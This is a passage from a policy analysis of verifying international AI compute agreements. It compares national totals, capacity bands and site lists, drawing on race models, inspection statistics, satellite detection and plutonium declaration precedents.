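| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Rivals are safest when neither knows what either side has, but governments know roughly what they have themselves, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Leaving spies aside, two rivals that declare nothing are in the "only its own" column, and exchanging exact and truthful figures would move them to "both know both".

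When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more often close together than both weak, which is why the extra knowledge does so much harm in the second row. Openness is safer only in the third row, where teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

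*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this structure for two states but drops the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research involves luck. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, the lead is the difference in scores and m is a parameter called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

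Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness (m), or how much a small lead decides the outcome. In the main illustration, which has enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. If a small lead does little to decide the outcome, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. A state that cannot see its rival's capability becomes careful more slowly, because it may still suspect that it is behind.

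Both papers find that hostility raises the risk and that knowing one's own capability never lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness usually does harm when hostility is at its highest, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it does so only if the race is also decisive. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, while nobody knows which methods will work, and high near the end. Publishing a narrow gap should therefore worry a government more if it thinks the AI race will be over in a few years than if it expects decades of research.

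Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four pieces of history:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not know it | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: no race | The missile race of the 1950s: dangerous |
| Rivals know it | The space race after Sputnik: dangerous | Most states without nuclear weapons: no race |

Each cell rests on one case chosen to fit the model, so the cases illustrate the model more than they support it. South Africa is a particularly loose fit. It had built six weapons by 1990 without provoking a race, but it was not a near-equal of either superpower, and both would have objected to its programme whatever the gap.

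Both models also fix each side's capability before play starts, so states can choose how careful to be but not how many chips to buy. If State B saw that State A had 9 million H100-equivalents, it would most likely order more of its own, and neither model includes that response.

#### How wide the gap is

The bottom right-hand cell of that table is encouraging for the worked case, because if a state stops racing when it knows it is far behind, publishing a ratio of 3.6 to 1 might lead State B to stop. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of states that may deploy a risky technology before they learn how to make it safe, gives reason for doubt. In that model, the laggard holds back when it is not very capable or when the rivals are only moderately hostile. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility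 is low.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that a lagging side acts out of desperation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The participants were not governments and had little at stake, but the result gives less reason to hope that seeing the gap will make the lagging side relax.

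A wide gap can also make it harder to strike a deal that prevents a race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When supremacy is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Governments that hid the gap from each other would struggle to tell whether it was in that range.

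### How secrecy can drive arming

There is a good case that hiding the gap makes rivals less safe. A government that does not know how much its rival has may prepare for the worst, and the rival then has to respond. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

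The missile gap, which Khrushchev's boasts helped to create, is the standard example. Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 American intercontinental missiles and 4 Soviet ones by 1961, when the United States learned the truth. They suggest that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the race. But the American force grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of those missiles arrived after Washington knew it was ahead, so uncertainty can explain the start of the build-up better than its size. Weapons programmes acquire budgets and supporters that a corrected estimate doesn't remove.

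A rival can take silence as an admission. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any fact that helps it, with or without a treaty. A rival who reasons this way will conclude that whatever the state keeps secret must be unfavourable. That conclusion can be badly wrong, as it was in Iraq, where American officials took secrets about Saddam's safety to be about weapons.

A rival can infer the most from a state's vagueness when that state chose to be vague and others did not. If a treaty requires both parties to file the same vague form, neither learns much about the other from the vagueness. They may still learn something from the negotiations, because each side will notice who asked for the vague form.

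A more recent model gives a different reason to prefer openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a constant rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

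They compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, racing prevails. If it is high, only pacing can last. In between, either can last, and a firm will do whichever it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the rivalry over superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it believes the other will.

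Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that breaks the pace can now build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, as long as the risk never rises high enough to deter racing by itself, pacing survives only if the delay is below a certain limit. That limit depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With the profit and discount figures from one of their examples and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the limit about seven times as long. When the danger is great enough, the firms keep to the pace however long the delay is.

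This result is compatible with the earlier race models. Players in those models move only once, so knowledge can only tempt or frighten them. In the repeated game they can respond to each other, and a threat of retaliation works only because each can see the other's progress. An agreement on AI would presumably last for years, so the repeated game is the better guide to it. The one-off models describe rivals with no agreement, or the last months of a race in which one side expects to win before the other can react.

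### When a blurred gap helps

Some leading powers would not join on any terms. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and concludes that it appeals to both sides only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leading state that does expect this has little reason to take part, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage. A vague declaration cannot change the mind of a state that is sure of winning. It could help at an earlier stage, while State A still suspects that State B may overtake it. But A would then be taking part because it was misinformed, and the arrangement would be in trouble once A's intelligence agencies worked out the truth.

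Daley describes how vagueness can also reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. A format that hides the gap but leaves compliance in doubt would start this cycle.

Uncertainty about a rival's intentions has different effects from uncertainty about its strength. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control becomes more likely when political upheaval makes a state less sure what its adversary wants. A government that is certain its enemy will cheat won't sign an agreement, but one that begins to doubt this may take the risk, though only with extensive monitoring. Such doubt therefore makes governments want more detailed declarations.

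Taken together, the models support blurring the gap only in fairly narrow circumstances. The rivals should be close and hostile, in a race that a small lead could decide, because exact figures then give both a reason to cut corners. Each should already have a reasonable idea of the other's strength, so that vague figures do not cause another false alarm like the missile gap. The missing detail must also not be needed to detect a violation. In the worked case, the two states could therefore round their totals fairly safely if each could still find a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents by other means.

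State A and State B do not obviously meet the first of these conditions. A has 3.6 times as much compute as B, and the race models' predictions about the effects of openness differ most when the gap is wide. The two states would come closer to meeting the condition if B started to catch up, which is also when A would most want exact figures. A format that both accept in the first year of an agreement may therefore no longer suit either of them by the fifth.

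None of this work tests a compute declaration. Coe and Vaynman study weapons and inspections. The race models deal with capability, and a stock of chips is only a rough proxy for that. The two models that compare private with public knowledge assume a rival's capability is either known exactly or drawn at random from a known range. A capacity band falls between those extremes, and neither paper works out how rivals would respond to one.

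## What the other side can check with a total and with a site list

State A and State B must each still be able to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the other's territory, no matter how they combine or round their figures. Their ability to do so depends partly on the rule they are enforcing. A declaration detailed enough to check a cap on national compute may be almost useless for checking a ban on large training runs.

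### What each rule needs

Under a warning duty, a state must tell the other before it starts a large training run. Scher and colleagues include this duty in their sketch of a gradual path to their full treaty, along with a confidential annual report on the locations and capacities of important data centres. To enforce the duty, each state has to know where a large run could take place. If the duty covers runs above 10²⁶ operations, then at the efficiency assumed in the draft treaty, 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of that size in about 12 days and 10,000 in about four months, but 1,000 would need more than three years. A list of State A's clusters above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be enough for State B. From a national total of 9 million, State B would learn only that A could carry out many such runs at once.

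A national total is best suited to a cap on compute, because the cap applies to the same figure that the state declares. The other state needs no information about individual sites if it has an independent way to test the total.

A ban on large training runs requires the most information to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the task into three steps: locating the compute, ruling out sites that could not support a large run, and checking that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. A site list that includes chip quantities and interconnects covers most of the first two steps. For the third, inspectors need evidence of what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which operators log their chips' work and inspectors confirm the logs, for instance by re-running some of the jobs on computers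 that both sides trust. The inspectors then check that the unexplained chip time is too little for a banned run.

Even small gaps in the logs could hide a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Such a run takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. State A's average site of 150,000 H100-equivalents supplies 3.6 million chip-hours a day, so leaving 1% of them unexplained for eight days would be enough to hide the run.

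*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the work into three tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared compute is used as the state claims, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Neither a total nor a site list is enough to confirm all three, but a list gives inspectors sites to start with.

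### Checking a total against supply

The usual way to test a national total is supply accounting, which works like an auditor's stock check:

chips held now = chips held at the last count + chips made + imports − exports − retirements

The other state estimates each item from sales records, customs data, company accounts and intelligence, then compares the result with the declared figure. Suppose that State A has doubled its stock in a year, from 4.5 million to 9 million H100-equivalents. State B's analysts might face something like this (the numbers are again invented):

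| Item | True figure for State A | How far out State B could be |
|---|---|---|
| Stock a year ago | 4.5 million | 450,000 |
| Made at home | 4.2 million | 500,000 |
| Imported | 1.2 million | 100,000 |
| Exported | 0.5 million | 100,000 |
| Retired | 0.4 million | 200,000 |
| Stock now | 9 million | Up to 1.35 million |

If all the errors are in the same direction, B's estimate is off by 15%. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error nearer 700,000 chips. But B can't rely on errors cancelling out, because a cheating state would hide chips where its rival sees least. For example, A could keep 200,000 chips that B's analysts assume it has scrapped, or run a factory harder than they think possible.

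If each side's estimate of the other's total could be off by 15%, State A could hide about 1.35 million H100-equivalents and State B about 375,000. A's hidden compute would equal more than half of B's entire stock and be enough for 13 of the hidden clusters that B is worried about, while B could hide only three. If the treaty capped each state at 10 million, A could declare 9 million and hold 10.35 million without B being able to show that A had broken the cap. To limit what the other could hide to a single cluster of 100,000, B would have to estimate A's stock to within about 1%, while A would have to estimate B's only to within 4%. An agreement based on totals alone therefore gives the leading power more room to cheat, unless its rival's estimates are much more accurate than its own.

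The errors need not be equal. In the earlier smuggling example, A's estimate of B's chip production could be wrong by 400,000 in either direction, which is 16% of B's stock even before counting the other items. Some parts of the real supply chain are easier to follow than others. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China's growing domestic industry is harder for outsiders to follow, and smuggling is harder still. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The gap between those two figures is nine times the violation in the worked case.

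A treaty could make the accounts more accurate. Article VI of the draft would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any plant where they could not do this. AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so the poorly documented old stock would gradually disappear. After about five years, inspectors might have followed nearly every working chip since it was made. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on totals, though the tracking would require a great deal of access to factories.

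Records might also account for most of the existing chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in enormous data centres and partly because manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest. In the worked case, the missing 1.5% would be 135,000 H100-equivalents for State A and 37,500 for State B, so A could still have a hidden cluster of the size B fears. In *additional research for plan a*, the group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

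Even an accurate account gives little help with what to do next. If State B's analysts conclude that A has 10.5 million H100-equivalents after A declared 9 million, they have grounds for suspicion but don't know which building to inspect. A can reply that B's estimates are wrong, and B may not be able to prove otherwise without revealing its sources. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) describes the same weakness in counts of weapons. A count above the limit is unlikely to be conclusive and may simply make people doubt the information behind it. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had this problem in Vienna, where they argued for years about how many soldiers the Eastern side had.

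### Testing the entries on a site list

Inspectors with a site list can visit some of the sites at random and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they also install cameras, so that no one can remove counted chips unnoticed. The state must file its list before it learns which sites the inspectors have picked, and the inspectors must arrive before it has time to move chips into or out of those sites.

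If the list has N sites, m of them falsely declared, and inspectors visit n, the chance that they reach at least one false entry is:

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit is to an honestly declared site.

Suppose State B lists 40 sites, has lied about four of them and must let inspectors visit ten chosen at random. Of the roughly 848 million possible sets of ten sites, about 254 million (30%) miss all four false entries, so inspectors have a 70% chance of finding at least one. If B leaves the false entries in place and inspectors draw a fresh sample of ten each year, the chance rises to 91% after two years and 97% after three.

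| False entries among 40 sites | 5 visits | 10 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that inspectors who visit a falsely declared site always notice the false declaration. If they noticed only half the time, ten visits would have a 42% chance of exposing at least one of the four false entries.

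The number of visits should also depend on the length of the list. State A has 60 sites, so ten visits would have only a 53% chance of finding at least one of four false entries. Inspectors would need about 15 visits there to match the odds that ten give them in State B. A treaty that gave both sides the same quota would be easier on the state with more sites, which here is also the leader.

Random inspections are less likely to find undeclared chips if a state hides them all at one site than if it spreads them across several. If State B hid its extra 100,000 H100-equivalents by adding 25,000 to each of four sites, inspectors would have a 70% chance of finding some of them. If it put them all in one building, the chance would drop to 25%. But a site declared at 62,500 H100-equivalents would then hold 162,500 and need more than twice the power supply and cooling that the declaration implied.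 Satellites can detect that sort of mismatch, so inspectors should probably not choose every site at random.

Negotiators can't use the formula to decide what chance of detection is high enough. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how Washington and Moscow disagreed in 1963 over the number of inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt the government could live with, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive verification.

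Random inspection of declared sites tests only whether the entries on the list are correct. If State B's 40 entries are all true but it has left out a 41st site, inspectors could visit all 40 and find no false entry.

### Why an unlisted cluster is a violation in itself

A site list helps with completeness less directly, by changing what a chance discovery proves. Suppose State A's satellites spot a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in State B that was unknown to A. If B has declared only a total of 2.5 million, it can say the cluster is part of that total, and A would have to count everything else B owns to refute this. But if B has filed a list of every cluster above an agreed size and this one isn't on it, B has broken the agreement, whatever its total.

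Fetter and Garwin worked out this idea for weapons. The parties would make as many tamper-proof tags as the treaty allowed weapons, and attach one to each weapon. A limit on numbers would then become a ban on untagged weapons. Inspectors would no longer need to count the whole force, since a single untagged weapon would be strong evidence of a violation.

In their example, a state has hidden 100 untagged mobile missiles in a permitted deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting any given missile there. The chance of spotting a particular missile is therefore only 0.2% per inspection, but the chance of spotting at least one of the 100 is about 18%. Four inspections a year would give an 80% chance of discovery within two years, whether the treaty allows 50 missiles or 5,000. By contrast, when a state checks a total, the same percentage error hides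 more weapons as the permitted force grows.

A site list also makes insiders more useful. A technician at an undeclared data centre may not know how many chips the country owns, and so would have nothing definite to report under a totals-only agreement. With a list, the technician can report the building, and the inspectorate can check whether it was declared.

Fetter and Garwin point out that tags can verify a limit without revealing where all the weapons are at one time. For compute, a state could register every chip's serial number but declare only a national total. Any unregistered chip that turned up would be a violation, and the rival would not have a list of addresses. This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, it would expose smuggled chips, which a lagging power may fear more than giving away addresses. Second, tags work only if someone has a chance to see the tagged items. Missiles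 and soldiers move around, but AI chips in use stay in locked buildings, so inspectors would need addresses to get inside and check them.

A site list can also leave disputes about what should have been declared. Fetter and Garwin imagine inspectors stopping an armed man in uniform with no tag and being told that he is a police officer, not a soldier. State B could similarly say that its unlisted building holds a weather computer, falls just below the size threshold or opened after the last quarterly update. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft avoids part of this dispute by covering any chips that could be configured for AI, whatever the owner says they are for.

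### How small a cluster intelligence could find

A rule against unlisted clusters deters cheating only if someone is likely to find them. States would do much of the searching with national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which it uses without the other side's help. Article X of the draft borrows language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences to forbid parties from interfering with these tools or deliberately hiding things from them, so putting a false roof over a data centre would itself be a violation.

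Scher and colleagues, who call 100,000 chips easy to find and 10,000 probably so but are unsure about 1,000, rate methods of international verification by the size of the cluster. They also give a date by which authorities should have registered clusters of each size:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time for a run of 10²⁴ operations | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records | Registered by |
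|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | – | Very useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | – | – | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | – | – | Very useful | Year 2 |

Large clusters are easy to spot mainly because they use so much electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, and needs transmission lines and substations that are visible even in commercial satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible too. It could also hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

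Researchers already do some of this work in public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, existing listings of data centres vary in accuracy and completeness, and satellite images provide an independent check. The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and other open sources to track the largest American sites. Its methods would probably work less well where permits are secret.

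#### A test of the 100,000 figure

The claim that nobody could easily hide 100,000 H100-equivalents assumes that the chips are in a fairly ordinary building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could put a cluster of that size on the seabed. The cluster would need roughly 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. A submarine cable could easily supply the power, and seawater would cool the pods.

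Once the pods were running, they would be hard to find. The current would normally disperse waste heat released 35 metres down before it noticeably warmed the surface. A listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, which in most cases means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

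Building and maintaining the cluster would be much riskier for the cheat. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables, and other states can track them. Large training runs also need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. To handle such failures underwater, the operator would have to keep sending ships or install many spares.

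Teague and colleagues conclude that a state determined to cheat would do better to build on land than underwater. It could use a mine with its own power supply and pass off the construction as mining, or put the chips in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They think that such sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but that underwater sites are harder to build in secret. Calling it "easy" to find 100,000 chips therefore seems a little too confident. It is probably easy for existing clusters, since few owners had any reason to hide them, but this is less certain for a cluster that a government has spent years planning to conceal.

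#### Splitting the cluster

State B could hide its 100,000 H100-equivalents by splitting them among ten sites of 10,000 or a hundred of 1,000 and linking them over a network. Smaller sites are harder to find with satellites and power monitoring. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on detecting secret data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices in data centres, whistleblower programmes and spying.

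Splitting the chips across many sites also creates problems. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an extreme version with tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it, and the state could never be sure that they would all keep the secret. It would also need to have hidden a large number of chips from the initial count. State B is more likely to use an intermediate number of sites, few enough to staff with trusted people and each too small to stand out in satellite images.

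The supply accounts are most useful here, and they work better with a list than with a total alone. State A can add up the 40 entries on B's list and compare the sum with its own estimate. If the list comes to 2.5 million H100-equivalents and A's estimate is 3 million, A has reason to think that sites are missing. It can then rule out the declared sites and look for unexplained power use, deliveries and construction elsewhere. A total would reveal the same discrepancy but give A no declared sites to rule out. Even a fairly short list can be useful for this. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1% would be 90,000 H100-equivalents in State A and 25,000 in State B.

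Under the draft treaty, a state that finds a suspicious site can ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors must get in within 24 hours of approval, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. A state could hardly remove 100,000 chips in that time, though it might well remove 16. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. A serious weakness is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

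### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that good results at declared sites prove little about what a state is doing elsewhere. Under the safeguards agreements of the time, a state declared its nuclear material and where it kept it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that none was missing. This system could catch a state that diverted declared material, but it was poorly suited to finding a separate, undeclared programme.

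Iraq built a nuclear weapons programme separate from the activities it declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and accounted for the declared fuel there. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile doing undeclared weapons work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. After the war, inspectors also found a large undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that safeguards focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones in other countries too.

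The failure led governments to strengthen the rules. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt on top of their existing agreements. States that adopt it must declare more, including some sites without nuclear material, such as buildings next to nuclear facilities. Inspectors can also visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty than before. A compute treaty modelled on the protocol would probably require states to declare chip factories, stores of spare chips and perhaps large users of electricity, as well as data centres.

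Baker finds no known major failure in countries where the stronger system applies. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a programme that nobody has discovered. Inspectors also still depend on national intelligence agencies to volunteer tips about where to look. Government intelligence prompted the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea and helped expose undeclared enrichment in Iran.

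In a compute agreement, this dependence would favour whichever side had the better satellites and spies. If State A could find unlisted clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents in State B, but B could find only those above 100,000 in A, identical site lists would give A much more assurance than B. The draft treaty narrows this difference by requiring its inspectorate to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, but it doesn't require either government to share what its own spies have found.

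## Declaring only national totals or capacity bands

Declaring a national total takes more work than it appears to, because the government must first find out what every large data centre in the country holds. The rival receives only a single number, but the government has to compile something close to a site list for its own use and then keep that list secret.

### Adding up a country's chips

The United States has come close to collecting the necessary data. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require companies and other organisations to report any "potential large-scale computing cluster" that they acquired, developed or possessed, as Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) explains. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the details in *Establishment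 of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Owners would have reported every quarter on clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and had links of 300 gigabits per second or faster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have reported their plans for the next six months.

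The American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents at the speed the draft treaty assumes. The hidden cluster of 100,000 in the worked case would have fallen just below it, as would State B's average site of 62,500. Suppose five of B's sites hold 200,000 H100-equivalents each and the other 35 share the remaining 1.5 million equally. B could then honestly declare only 1 million of its 2.5 million. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would catch almost everything, but B's government would have to collect reports from many universities and small companies. Two states' totals are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

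President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. FR Tracker (2024) still lists the reporting rule as proposed, with comments closed since October 2024, so American companies appear to have no general federal duty to report the clusters they own.

The US government does collect figures on chip sales. Since January 2026, companies that want to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China have had to show that the total processing performance of those exports will not exceed half that of their shipments to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also list intended remote users in China and certain other countries. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also requires exporters to report shipments to exempt American-headquartered customers, according to Morrison Foerster.

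Sales figures don't show where a chip is two years later or whether it has been scrapped. But the sellers already add up their chips in the unit the draft treaty uses, so the US government could start from their records if it had to file a total quickly.

China goes further and publishes national totals. Its National Data Administration reported 280 exaflops (280 billion billion operations per second) of computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 exaflops of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI capacity. The industry ministry reported 788 exaflops of intelligent computing alone for mid-2025. AI capacity is unlikely to have grown ninefold in six months, so the two bodies were probably measuring different things, perhaps speeds on numbers of different lengths. If the 788 exaflops are 16-bit operations, they equal about 800,000 H100s. The 280-exaflop total includes ordinary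 servers and scientific supercomputers as well as AI chips, so nobody could convert it into H100-equivalents without knowing the proportions.

Other governments have had similar trouble. OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that no country had enough data on its own AI compute, and that experts had been unable to define one unit covering hardware, software and everything else involved. Only 27% of respondents to the report's survey said they measured their AI compute. Many machines also do AI work only part of the time. Machine learning used less than 15% of Google's energy between 2019 and 2021. The draft treaty avoids this problem by counting every chip that could do AI work. That makes a national total much easier to compile, but a worse guide to how much AI a country is developing.

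### Rented chips and chips abroad

A government also has to decide which chips count as its own. The OECD asks whether compute should count as domestic if a foreign company owns it or if it is located abroad. The draft treaty counts chips by location, but American export law increasingly depends on who controls the user. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers even subsidiaries outside China if their parent company is headquartered there, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule applied the same test to rented chips. An American negotiator who wanted a treaty to count by location would be asking China to accept a different definition from the one Washington enforces.

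If two states count chips by different rules, they will count some twice and miss others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the amounts of chemicals that exporting and importing states declared often did not match, partly because members had not agreed what "import" and "export" meant. According to a WTO document, they settled the matter in 2008, eleven years after the convention took effect, by defining an import as the physical movement of a chemical into a state's territory.

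### National totals for plutonium

Nine governments have an arrangement that handles foreign-owned stocks better. In December 1992 the countries with the most civil plutonium began meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because they were worried about growing stocks of separated plutonium, which a state could use in a weapon far more easily than plutonium still in spent fuel. They decided to set the rules among themselves, while the agency hosted the meetings and published the results, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland reached agreement in late 1997.

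Each of the nine states undertook to publish its plutonium holdings as of 31 December every year. The form, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), divides the national total into four lines, for plutonium stored at reprocessing plants, plutonium in the course of manufacture, finished fuel and anything held elsewhere. It has no space for plant names. States round each figure to the nearest 100 kilograms and report amounts under 50 kilograms only as "under 50 kilograms". They round figures for plutonium in spent fuel to the nearest 1,000 kilograms.

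Rounding plutonium stocks to the nearest 100 kilograms makes almost no difference when comparing countries' totals. France reported 113.7 tonnes for the end of 2024, and 100 kilograms is less than a tenth of one per cent of that. The rounding matters more for estimating how many bombs a stock could make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so a rounded figure can be wrong by up to 50 kilograms, or about six bombs' worth. Governments usually know their stocks more exactly than they report them. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks figures for separated plutonium should be accurate to well within 100 kilograms.

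Three notes below the main lines deal with ownership. States report how much of the plutonium in the country belongs to foreigners, how much of their own is abroad, and how much is in international shipment. A compute declaration could copy the first two notes. Suppose that State B rents 400,000 H100-equivalents in State C, a third country, and that State C's companies rent 100,000 in B:

| Line on the form | State B | State C |
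|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 2.5 million | 600,000 |
| Of these, used by foreigners | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Chips used abroad | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| *Total by location* | 2.5 million | 600,000 |
| *Total by user* | 2.8 million | 300,000 |

B and C would no longer have to agree on a single rule, since anyone could work out both totals from the first three lines. The lines could also be checked against each other, because the amount B says it uses in C should match what C says foreigners use there. Plutonium declarations allow this kind of check. Japan reported owning 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, with 8.6 tonnes of it in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). A Japanese government report puts 21.7 tonnes of the rest in Britain and 14.1 in France. Britain declared 24.1 tonnes of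 foreign plutonium and France 14.45, so both totals were large enough to include what Japan reported. If France had declared 10 tonnes, one of the two governments would have had to explain the discrepancy.

The check works only if states fill in the lines, and several did not. Through 2003, Germany left out both foreign plutonium in the country and its own plutonium abroad, and Belgium left out the foreign plutonium it held. China would be tempted to leave out rented chips, because an honest entry would show U.S. officials how much overseas compute they had failed to cut off.

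No inspectors check the declarations. IAEA or European safeguards, applied for other reasons, cover only about 146 of the 379 tonnes of plutonium that eight of the nine states declared for the end of 2024. Outsiders have to rely on the owner's declaration for the other 232 tonnes.

#### When China stopped reporting

China's early declarations gave nothing away. It skipped the reports for 1997 and 1999, and every figure it gave for the other years up to 2003 was zero. The last report, attached to a diplomatic note of 18 September 2017 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), covered holdings at the end of 2016. It showed 40.9 kilograms. By 2 March 2026 China had filed nothing for any of the eight years since, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. (Accounts give different dates for the break.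 The Stockholm research institute SIPRI says 2016, the last year that China reported on, while others say 2017, the year it last filed.)

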